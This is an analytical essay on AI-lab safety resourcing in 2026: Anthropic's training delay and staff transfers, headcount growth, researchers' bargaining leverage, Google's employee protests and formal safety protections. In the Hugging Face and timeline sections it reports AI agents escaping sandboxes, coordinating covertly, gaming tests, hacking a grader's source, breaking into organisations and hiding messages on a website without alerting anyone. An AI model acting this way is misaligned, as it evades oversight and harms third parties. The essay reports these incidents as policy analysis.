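Anthropic also postponed pretraining of that model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. He called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to the same report, METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified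 tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, they improve about as much in six weeks as they previously did in three months.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up for part of it. Anthropic had also postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were too weak, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*.

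A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. This is roughly the response that Amodei's theory of recruits and rivals predicts, but it was a policy proposal and came with no matching transfer of staff.

### A timeline of 2026

The order of events rules out some explanations. Most of the incidents in the table come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and the dates of OpenAI's pause come from unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

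| Date in 2026 | Event | Resources or time for safety |
|---|---|---|
| July | Employees of frontier companies publish *Pacing the Frontier* | |
| Mid-July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face; OpenAI says so on 21 July | |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three organisations during tests | |
| 5 August | Meta's Muse model is reported to have broken into another company during a test | |
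| August | | Anthropic reportedly moves about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress | Anthropic promises to admit outside evaluators |
| September | | OpenAI reportedly shifts 5 to 10 percent of its compute to safety |
| 18 September | Google reports that Gemini broke into three companies in May | |
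| 20 September to 1 October | A research model gets past OpenAI's network isolation | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 29 September | Six technology companies sign the White House accord | |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading | |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes his second essay | Anthropic moves more than 100 staff and delays pretraining by at least six weeks |

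### The attack on Hugging Face

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. According to WYSO, over several months in 2026 more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents used at least one previously unknown software flaw to escape from environments meant to isolate them, then found ways to communicate and divide up tasks. One agent led an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and about 700 followed. Most were trying to reach the source code of the software that would grade their test, although they had already found a way to cheat on the test. None of them alerted a person. Agents also compromised part of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

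After the attack, OpenAI isolated its training environments from the internet and introduced a system called Control Room, which lets staff monitor and stop the jobs that models are running, according to Inc. Russia. These measures would make another escape less likely, so the attack explains them well.

The attack also influenced Anthropic. In his September essay, Amodei named it as one of two things that had convinced him to call for slower progress, neither of which was a complaint from staff. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI.

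But the attack is a weaker explanation for the November delay, which Anthropic announced more than four months later. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the delay. Google and Meta also had break-ins and do not appear to have announced transfers on a similar scale. An incident alone evidently doesn't make a company move senior researchers, though the break-ins at Google and Meta were smaller than OpenAI's.

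### What the researchers contributed

Amodei's September essay borrows the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees' July statement and links to its website. Amodei had long worried about AI risk, but he thought that pausing made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling later ones. By September he was calling for slower progress, and two of his demands, government action and time to make models safe, were close to the employees' demands.

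Coxon's influence is harder to establish. Amodei's essay came out four days after Coxon resigned. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that the essay repeated Coxon's diagnosis point by point without naming him, but did not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone. Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months", which would mean he changed his mind before Coxon resigned. The August transfer of engineers can't have been a response to Coxon.

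By the end of November Anthropic had decided to delay its own training whether or not its rivals did the same. Staff were still pressing the company. On 24 November, according to unwire.hk, Axios reported that some researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to stop training new models, and that others feared managers would put commercial interests first. The article can hardly have caused the delay, which Amodei announced six days later, because Anthropic had planned to begin the run that month and had probably already made its decision. But the arguments inside the company could have influenced it, since they must have begun before reporters heard about them.

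Researchers at OpenAI had a more direct effect on a release. KTVU reports that the company halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because of safety concerns its researchers had raised. Some of them were presumably reporting poor test results, which is as much a formal duty as informal pressure. The halt may have given the company's safety teams some time.

### Share sales and governments

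In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions one possible cynical reading of Amodei's September essay, that it was a marketing ploy before Anthropic's share sale, but he chose to take Amodei at his word.

The timing suggests that the listing was not the main reason. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators in September, while it was still looking for buyers, but it announced the more expensive measures, the delay and the larger transfer of researchers, after 19 November, once it had raised $81 billion. This fits a company that could afford to be careful once it had the money. A listed company still wants a high share price, however, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading has many causes, but the rise makes it harder to describe the delay as a sacrifice.

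More than 15 American states opened investigations of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, WYSO reports. The investigations gave the company another reason to improve its security. President Trump, by contrast, dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax", according to Ghaffary, and rejected new rules. The accord of 29 September called for internal controls and outside auditors, so it better explains why evaluators arrived than why researchers were transferred.

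Amodei also wanted a federal law. His second essay proposes one that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement and slower progress when safety lags behind. He presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards that framework. A company that has already delayed a model can argue more convincingly for a law requiring delays, and such a law would also keep its rivals from gaining an advantage from its caution.

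### What would have happened anyway

Security and monitoring would probably have received more people even without pressure from researchers. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur, and any company with that many would add security staff. OpenAI would have had to contain its agents even if nobody on its staff had cared about AI risk, if only because customers, state investigators and Hugging Face all had reason to demand it.

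The delay and the transfer of researchers from pretraining seem less likely without staff who took the danger seriously. Anthropic's chief executive largely agreed with its worried employees, so it isn't possible to say how much each contributed, and his support may have mattered more than theirs. But a company that orders 100 researchers onto safety work risks losing those who would rather build models, and that risk is smaller if many of the researchers have already called for slower progress. In the bargaining model, their views make it easier for an executive to do what he was already inclined to do.

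The public record does not show whether the attack or Coxon's resignation mattered more. Anthropic could narrow the uncertainty by releasing records of when it decided on each transfer, who proposed it and what reasons they gave. If an alignment team had asked for people in June and managers agreed only after the attack, the attack would have mattered most. If managers had refused again in August and agreed after Coxon resigned, his resignation would have mattered more.

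### How much reaches long-horizon research

The announcements mostly describe work on models that exist or will exist soon. Anthropic set up restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft, and began replacing outside software with its own. It was improving its training data and environments, and checking whether new algorithms would make models harder to monitor. This work may prevent serious harm, but the company needs most of it to train and release its next model.

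Some of the other resources moved to safety work may support long-horizon research. In September Amodei said that the time gained should go to operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. Interpretability and part of alignment fit the definition of long-horizon research. If the 100 people in the November transfer had split evenly between alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, about 25 would have gone to alignment, and perhaps half of those to problems beyond the next model. This is a guess, but a dozen experienced people would be a valuable addition to a field of about 600 technical researchers.

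Monitoring could also push up safety's share of compute without helping long-horizon research. About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, Business Today reports, and a monitoring system checks every action before an agent carries it out. If Anthropic counts those checks as safety work, the share will tend to rise as it uses more agents to build its next model. A useful breakdown would separate checks on today's agents from research on future systems.

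Anthropic's new waiting period may do more for long-horizon research than the staff transfers. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use the model once the company clears it for internal use, so they would have up to two weeks to study it without competing with capability researchers for access. Anthropic calls this an experiment and may lengthen the period, and Amodei wants a law that would require 60 to 90 days. Even three months is short for research that may take years, but an early start with each new model would help.

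Anthropic can still reverse all of this and return researchers to pretraining whenever it chooses. OpenAI's pause lasted eleven days, and Anthropic's delay will end when the company is satisfied with its own progress. In September, Anthropic wrote that it would expect its measurements to shift if companies coordinated on pacing, but it did not promise a minimum share for safety in the meantime. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reprints a list by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who points out that the company's current safety policy drops its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered with a list of costly choices the company had made for safety, including its delay of the Mythos model.

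Outside evaluators should eventually be able to check the compute figures, since Anthropic wants them to monitor such measurements. In an early result of this access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Anthropic could use the same argument to keep a detailed account of safety compute secret, because the account would also show rivals how it divides the rest of its chips.

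## What growth does to researchers' leverage

Anthropic could move more than 100 technical staff to safety work in November 2026 partly because it had thousands of employees to choose from, up from 85 at the start of 2023. Growth gives a company more money and people for safety research, but it can also weaken its researchers' power to demand them.

### Headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic

Neither company has published its headcount year by year, so these figures come from press reports and the prospectus Anthropic had to file before selling shares to the public. Pasricha wrote in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that Anthropic had grown from 85 people to 300 in a year. According to Contrary Research, Dario Amodei said in November 2024 that the company had gone from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year, so the year Pasricha described was almost certainly 2023. Anthropic had about 5,300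 people on 30 September 2026, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus.

OpenAI had about 770 employees at the start of 2024 and more than 1,500 late that year, according to CIO and Leader's *OpenAI plans to scale upto 8,000 employees by 2026*. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had 4,500 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, though Reuters could not confirm the plan (The Indian Express, *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*).

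| When | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | – | 85 |
| Start of 2024 | about 770 | about 300 |
| Late 2024 | more than 1,500 | about 950 |
| 2025 | roughly 4,000 | about 1,100, probably early in the year |
| Spring 2026 | 4,500 | about 3,000 |
| 30 September 2026 | – | about 5,300 |

The spring 2026 figure for Anthropic comes from Palazzolo (2026), in *Anthropic*, an organisation chart updated in May, and may be an older count.

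Safety staff are hard to hire as fast as AI companies are growing. The technical AI safety field doubled in three years, while Anthropic grew more than tenfold in two. By Daniel Kokotajlo's count, about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on AGI safety before the departures of 2024, roughly 4 percent of its 770 employees. To keep that share at 8,000 employees, OpenAI would need about 310 safety staff, half the number of people who worked full-time on technical AI safety worldwide in 2025.

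It is unclear whether the share has fallen. Olson's estimate of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI would also be roughly 4 percent of 4,500. But her estimate may include more kinds of safety work than Kokotajlo's, which covered only AGI safety. Two counts a few years apart, using the same definition of safety staff, would settle the question.

Becoming a smaller share of a company's staff doesn't by itself make researchers easier to replace, because hiring a thousand salespeople doesn't make up for losing the head of an interpretability team. It mostly weakens their influence when they speak up. The 394 OpenAI employees who signed the July 2026 statement on pacing would have been half the company in November 2023, but by 2026 they were at most 9 percent. Whether a protest threatens the company also depends on who signs it, and the signers of this one included the chief scientist and the chief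 research officer.

### Who joins a large company

Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, according to Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, so at least four in five employees had been there for less than 21 months. Amodei had slowed hiring in 2024 to protect quality, saying that "talent density beats talent mass". Demand for Claude evidently outweighed that concern.

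Many of the new jobs have little to do with research. In September 2025 Anthropic planned to triple its staff outside the United States and expand its applied AI team, which helps customers use its models, fivefold within the year (Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025)). OpenAI planned to hire mostly for product development, engineering, research and sales, and Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) links the plan to its attempt to win back business customers from Anthropic. Employees outside research may care about AI risk, but a delayed release will affect their work in a way that an argument over compute for interpretability won't.

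The reasons for joining have probably changed too. People who joined Anthropic in 2021 were betting on a start-up whose founders had left OpenAI over safety, but by the spring of 2026 new hires were joining a company that investors had just valued at $380 billion. Anthropic's personnel costs were $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly two-thirds of it in stock, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. That averages about $200,000 of stock per employee for the quarter, although individual amounts differ greatly.

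None of this proves that newer staff care less. Jacob Coxon, for example, joined in 2026 and gave up his shares after four months. A fairer test would compare the hiring years of those who signed the July statement with those of colleagues who didn't. The organisers could publish this comparison without naming anyone, but they haven't.

Growth also gives a company more people who can do each job. Anthropic moved dozens of staff out of pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference in the autumn of 2026 and still planned to start pretraining its next model in January. The company of 85 would probably have had to stop work on its next model if it had moved that many people. In the bargaining model, this spare capacity raises f, the company's fallback if a researcher leaves.

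### Distance from the decision

In a small company, the person who allocates the chips may sit in the same meeting as the person asking for them. In a large one, several managers separate them, and a proposal can get lost along the way, as Alex Turner's 25 pages on military contracts did at Google.

Signed contracts also put some decisions beyond anyone's control. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, almost entirely on computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, and a year at that rate would not quite cover the $69.8 billion. A researcher who asks for slower releases is asking the company to earn less while it owes these sums. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash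 and short-term investments even before it sold its shares, so it could afford to pause for some months, but it couldn't easily afford to stop growing.

Outside shareholders are a smaller obstacle to researchers' leverage than one might expect. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that any four of them can decide an ordinary question. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic, but thezvi notes that their shares carry no votes.

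*Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, a 2026 commentary in the Los Angeles Times, objects to the founders' control of the company because public shareholders will have "zero voice" and must trust the founders to do right by humanity. The same control is convenient for a safety researcher with access to the founders, because she needs to persuade only four people and a hostile investor can't remove them. Google and Meta are similar in that their founders hold most of the votes.

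Investors can still influence a company without voting. Employees who hold stock watch the share price, and Anthropic will need more capital if its compute commitments keep growing. Amazon and Google are also its suppliers, with cloud contracts worth $110 billion and $111 billion respectively. So far the pressure hasn't shown in public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that models were safe, and said Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure. Eleven days later he delayed the next training run, and the shares rose.

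That delay surprised readers of the prospectus, which had led thezvi to conclude in October that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, and that the company was playing down its willingness to pay for safety. A prospectus is a cautious legal document written for investors, so it is a poor guide to what the founders would do in either direction.

OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027, so its employees still depend on the share sales that the company arranges for them.

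### When the same share costs ten times as much

In the earlier bargaining example, a researcher who threatened to leave could win at most 8 million dollars of compute, so winning a 100 million dollar safety programme took thirteen researchers acting together. This section calls the 8 million her margin.

Suppose the company's compute bill grows tenfold and safety researchers want the same share of it as before. The programme now costs 1 billion. The number of researchers who must act together is that cost divided by each researcher's margin, rounded up. At a margin of 8 million, that is 125.

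The margin may not stay at 8 million, however. An improvement to a model is worth more when more customers use it, and a mistake in a training run costs more when the run is larger. If the margin rises as fast as the compute bill, the company's growth makes no difference:

| Cost of the programme | Margin per researcher | Researchers needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $8 million | 13 |
| $1 billion | $8 million | 125 |
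| $1 billion | $16 million | 63 |
| $1 billion | $40 million | 25 |
| $1 billion | $80 million | 13 |

The margin is the value of her work (v) minus the company's fallback (f) minus her outside offer (o). In the original example these were 30, 10 and 12 million. If all three grow tenfold, the margin becomes 300 − 100 − 120, or 80 million. But f tends to rise faster than the others, because a larger company has more people who could take over her work. If f is 160 million instead of 100 million, the margin is 20 million and it takes 50 researchers to win the programme. If f is 180 million, the margin is zero and no number of such researchers can win anything.

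The number of people with any leverage is also limited. If 60 people at the company are hard to replace, a campaign that needs 125 such people cannot succeed, however united they are. A campaign that needs 25 would have to recruit almost half of them.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that a tenfold increase is realistic. The earlier estimate assumed that half of its 2025 computing bill went to research, which put one percentage point of research compute at about $37 million, or five researchers' margins. If half of the $69.8 billion due over the next year also goes to research, one point will cost about $350 million. That equals 44 researchers' margins at their earlier size, or five if each margin has risen to about $70 million.

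Researchers' leverage may have risen a good deal. Anthropic's revenue per employee went from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, according to Mint. This is a crude measure of a researcher's value, since much of the increase comes from selling the same models to more people. But it suggests that the marginal value of the scarcest researchers has grown several times over, and that the number of researchers needed has grown less than spending on compute.

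Growth, by contrast, makes it easier to win a programme with a fixed cost. A team that needs $100 million of compute to study a medium-sized model would have taken almost 3 percent of Anthropic's research compute in 2025 and would take about 0.3 percent in the coming year, on the same assumptions. Researchers who can work at that scale are better off asking for a fixed sum than for a share of compute. A fixed sum does not suit researchers who must study the newest model, because their costs rise with the model's size.

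### Google from 2018 to 2026

Google's staff have protested for longer than anyone else's in the industry, and against a company that was already large.

In 2017 Google agreed to work on Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. After employees learned of the contract, about 4,000 of them signed a letter in the spring of 2018 telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war. About a dozen resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. A week later Google published principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

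The signatories were fewer than 5 percent of the company's roughly 85,000 employees at the time. They won partly because Google gave up little. Press reports valued the contract at between $9 million and $15 million, though internal emails mentioned hopes of far more. A few engineers also had bargaining power. Bloomberg reported that nine of them had refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates one customer's data from everyone else's. Google needed this feature to bid for more sensitive military work.

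The next big dispute was about research itself. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied harms such as bias. In late 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google's employees from it. She set conditions for complying and said she would discuss a leaving date if Google did not meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation at once, while Gebru says Google fired her. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the distress and promised a review, but he did not reverse the decision.

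Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Samy Bengio, the senior scientist who had managed both women, resigned that April.

In May 2021 Google said it would double its AI ethics staff to 200 over the following years. This is the closest Google has come to creating research jobs in response to a protest. But Google put the work under a new leader, and the two researchers who had built the team's reputation were gone. The team mainly studied harm from systems already in use, so most of its work would fall outside long-horizon safety research.

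By 2024 Google was less patient with employee protest. In 2021 it and Amazon had signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. On 16 April 2024 employees protesting the contract occupied offices in New York and California, including that of Thomas Kurian, who now ran the cloud business. Police arrested nine of them. Google kept the contract and dismissed 28 people within days and, by the organisers' count, about 50 in all. Pichai told staff that work was not the place to argue about politics.

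A gentler protest at Google DeepMind was no more successful. In May 2024 nearly 200 employees signed a letter asking the laboratory to end its ties with military organisations. They made up about 5 percent of its staff, the same proportion as in the Maven protest. TIME reported in August that they had received no meaningful response.

Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values. In 2026 Google signed the Pentagon agreement that Turner had tried to stop. The protest that autumn against the clause barring some British staff from criticising the company won a concession, but Google gave up almost nothing by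 granting it, as with its concession over Maven in 2018.

Growth may help explain why Google's employees had less leverage in 2024 than in 2018, since its parent company more than doubled its staff in that time. But Google had also cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, which gave employees reason to doubt they could easily find another job. AI had become the centre of its business, and rivals were selling AI to the military. Employees had also occupied an executive's office, which gave Google a justification for dismissals that a petition would not have.

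The cost of a demand explains the results better than company size does. Google gave up Project Maven, a contract worth perhaps $15 million, in 2018, but did not give up Project Nimbus, worth $1.2 billion, in 2024. OpenAI's president gave up a $25 million donation in 2026, when the company was far larger than in 2023. Growth matters mainly because it raises the cost of what researchers want. A share of compute for safety that would have cost as much as the Maven contract was worth when a company was small now costs more than the Nimbus contract.

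### If AI does the research

A company's fallback when a researcher leaves improves faster if AI can do that researcher's work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, though people still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so the trend is probably more reliable than the percentages themselves.

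The amended prospectus gives other measures. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, and the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Rai. The increase in code overstates any increase in the value of an engineer's work, since code is easy to produce in excess. But engineers now spend more of their time directing and checking the AI's work, and fewer people may be able to do the same job. In April, the list price of Anthropic's internal use of Claude passed its monthly spending on staff, excluding stock.

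This could make researchers either less scarce or more. Michael Kremer's O-ring theory (1993), named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, helps explain why. In Kremer's model, a product has value only if every step in making it goes right.

Suppose a research project has ten steps and is worth $100 million only if all of them succeed. A senior researcher handles the last step and gets it right 90 percent of the time, while her replacement would manage 60 percent. If people do the other nine steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success, all nine go right about 39 percent of the time. Replacing her costs the company an expected 0.39 × 0.3 × $100 million, or about $12 million. If AI agents raise the success rate of each of the nine steps to 99 percent, all nine go right about 91 percent of the time, and replacing her costs about $27 million. Automating her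 colleagues' work has more than doubled her leverage. If the agents then learn to do the last step as well as she does, her leverage disappears.

Researchers' leverage therefore depends on which steps still need them. Judging by the prospectus, Claude is already running experiments, processing training data and automating evaluations and safety audits. Anthropic also reported in 2026 that AI agents can fix alignment failures, which is closer to an alignment researcher's work than writing code is. An agent can work on a failure once somebody has described it and can measure whether it is gone. Noticing a failure that no test covers is much harder to automate, and so is deciding whether a fix removed a bad tendency or only taught the model to hide it.

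Long-horizon safety research deals largely with those harder questions, so its senior researchers may stay scarce for longer than most engineers. Anthropic's own warnings support this. If AI helps to build its successors, flaws could pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate", and new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. An AI that might share those flaws would be poorly suited to finding them, so human researchers would still be needed.

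If managers are satisfied with the audits Claude carries out, they may see no gap when a safety researcher leaves, even if there is one. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it is confident its investments in safety techniques will let it manage the risks and get "substantially more leverage" from Claude in developing models.

Safety researchers could also lose their most useful allies, the capability researchers, whose work the companies are trying hardest to automate. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop", with AI building better AI, and that it will lose to rivals if it fails. A company that succeeded could train its next model without most of the people who signed the July statement, so their objections would do it much less harm. It would also have more reason to give its chips to agents than to people studying questions that take a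 long time to answer.

Departures of specialists would provide useful evidence. If a company loses several of its best pretraining researchers in 2027 and its next model appears on schedule, automation has probably raised f a great deal. If the model is late, or the company makes very large offers to get them back, the remaining experts matter more than before.

### What growth gives researchers

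Growth has made many researchers rich enough to carry out a threat to leave. In February 2026 Anthropic arranged for current and former employees to sell $5 billion to $6 billion of shares, according to the investment research company Sacra. *An important barometer for investors' AI appetite* (Dina, 2026) reports that when the company listed in November, staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day. Exame estimated in August that a $100,000 grant from 2023 was worth about $23 million. If the grant had vested and that estimate still held, its owner could have sold about $2.3 million of shares that day.

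Most other holders must wait up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027. Before then, much of an employee's wealth is in shares she cannot sell, and she may not want to do anything that would lower their price. After that, she can sell whatever has vested. Early employees have the most to sell, and they are also the most likely to have joined for the mission and the hardest to replace. Someone hired in 2026 still has nearly all of her shares left to vest.

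Wealth makes it easier to leave for any reason, though. A researcher with $20 million may resign in protest, but she may also start a company or stop working. Hirschman's warning about easy exit applies here, because the researchers whose wealth makes it easiest to stay and argue can also leave most easily. If the early employees gradually leave after May without making any threats, Anthropic will lose the people whose threats would have carried the most weight.

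Some of the money may create jobs elsewhere. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, although the pledges don't bind them. Employees have pledged shares too. The company has given them votes on a few special matters, almost entirely in proportion to their pledges, according to thezvi. Each founder's remaining stake is worth billions, so even a small part of these gifts could pay for more independent safety research than exists now. That would raise o, the outside offer, for a safety researcher who doesn't want to work for a rival, but it wouldn't give her access to unreleased models.

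Larger companies also attract more scrutiny. OpenAI faced state and Senate investigations after the attack on Hugging Face, and outside researchers looked for other incidents. According to WYSO, they found that another group of OpenAI's agents had probably been using a German website as a message board since May, and wrote that OpenAI appeared to know about it and had not disclosed it. This scrutiny makes managers more likely to listen when an employee raises a concern, because they have to consider what would happen if an outsider found the problem first.

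A stock market listing adds to this, since the company must report to its investors. Anthropic's prospectus put its models' record of unintended and harmful actions at the top of a list of 88 risks, and employees can now point to that text when a manager plays down the same danger. The prospectus also gave outsiders the headcount and compute commitments used in much of the arithmetic above. But no securities rule specifically requires a company to disclose how much of its compute goes to safety research. Lawyers will also look more carefully at what its researchers say in public once a careless remark can move the share price.

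A few people may gain more leverage from growth than these general effects suggest. Wasting 1 percent of the compute bill due over the next year would cost Anthropic about $700 million. A researcher who can prevent that has a stronger position than anyone had at a company of 85 people, and she doesn't need 124 colleagues to join her before the founders will listen.

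## How formal protections compare

A researcher whom the founders listen to may leave, and the founders may change their minds. A formal protection should hold in either case, even after the people who argued for it have left. The table compares the main kinds of formal protection on the same four questions.

| Protection | What it protects | Who can withdraw it | What withdrawal would cost | Does it outlast the people who won it? |
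|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute share in a contract | Chips for safety research, if the contract defines the research and the total | The company and the other party, by agreement | A lawsuit, if the company acts alone | Yes, until the contract ends |
| Compute share in a board resolution | The same | The board | Some bad press, if anyone finds out | Until the directors change their minds |
| Company safety policies | Tests, safeguards and reports | The company | Bad press and lost trust among recruits | Yes, but successors can rewrite them |
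| Mission-holding bodies | A say in who sits on the board | Founders and shareholders, to varying degrees | A public fight over the company's purpose | Yes, if new members care as much |
| Outside assessors | Access to models and some right to publish | The company, when the agreement ends | Bad press and questions from governments | Yes |
| Statutes | Published plans, incident reports and some whistleblowers | Legislatures | A political fight | Yes |
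| Money for outside research | Salaries and some chips at universities and non-profits | The donor, before paying | Embarrassment | Yes, after payment |

### What the formal rules guarantee

Only a fixed compute share would guarantee chips to safety researchers inside a company. No frontier company is known to have adopted one by contract or board resolution, and OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge took neither form. A contract needs a second party with a reason to sue, such as a foundation that pays for part of the research. A board resolution binds managers, but the same directors can repeal it at their next meeting, and outsiders may never learn that it existed.

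Company safety policies mostly cover what a company does before and after it releases a model. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources", but the policy gives no figure, and the resources are for carrying out the policy. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, one of which was to build a system that could find ways around its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished the system in October 2026, almost three months early. Publishing the goal may well have helped, but the work protects products already on sale.

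Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences who runs the company. Under its original design, described in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees would eventually elect three of five directors. The prospectus still gives them a majority, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, but Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust directly elects only three of seven directors. It nominates the seventh, who may hold the deciding vote, but needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. The trust also can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Trustees who wanted a fixed share of compute for safety would have to find directors willing to vote for it, and the founders could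 probably block the one who would complete a majority.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has appointed the company's directors since a restructuring in October 2025, and its safety committee can hold back a release. It has no comparable rule that reserves chips or staff for research. The staff revolt that brought back Sam Altman in November 2023 showed that a body responsible for a company's mission needs some support among employees to take drastic action.

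Outside assessors examine models and safeguards, and according to Amodei they had begun work inside Anthropic by November. Their agreements don't increase the budgets of the company's own researchers, although assessors could check a company's figures on compute. Anthropic's policy sets sensible standards for such work. An outside reviewer of its risk reports can't have a financial interest in the company, and may publish criticism of Anthropic's conduct as long as it doesn't reveal company secrets. However, the policy requires a reviewer only if a report covers a very capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

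Statutes are harder to withdraw, but they mostly require documents and tests. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents, though WYSO notes that the threshold for reporting is high. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect in January 2027. Under the EU AI Act, companies with the most powerful general models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Violations can bring fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, which at Anthropic's latest quarterly rate would be about $2 billion.

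None of the three laws sets a minimum for safety research. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed and Meta refused to sign, comes closest. Signatories promise suitable staff, money and computing power for the people who manage the risks of their models. The code doesn't specify how much, and a company could meet it without funding any research that looks beyond its next few releases.

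A company also decides what goes into the plan that SB 53 obliges it to follow. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with the law, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI. Breaking a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy is therefore probably not a breach of the law. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, complained that the compliance framework has no binding rules on models that Anthropic uses only internally. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi. Calvin also objected that a federal bill Anthropic had drafted would have overridden significant parts of state law, so protections in a statute can be lost when a later one passes.

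Grants for research outside the companies guarantee resources, because a university that has received a grant can spend it whatever happens at the company that paid. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside research on controlling superhuman AI. Five months later it disbanded its own team working on the same problem, but it had no power to disband a university team.

Anthropic has pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, Head Topics reports. Five percent was worth about $100 billion when the company listed, although public benefit covers much more than safety research. Outside researchers usually can't study unreleased models, so grants from the fund are a poor substitute for an internal team's chips.

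### Anthropic's pledge to pause

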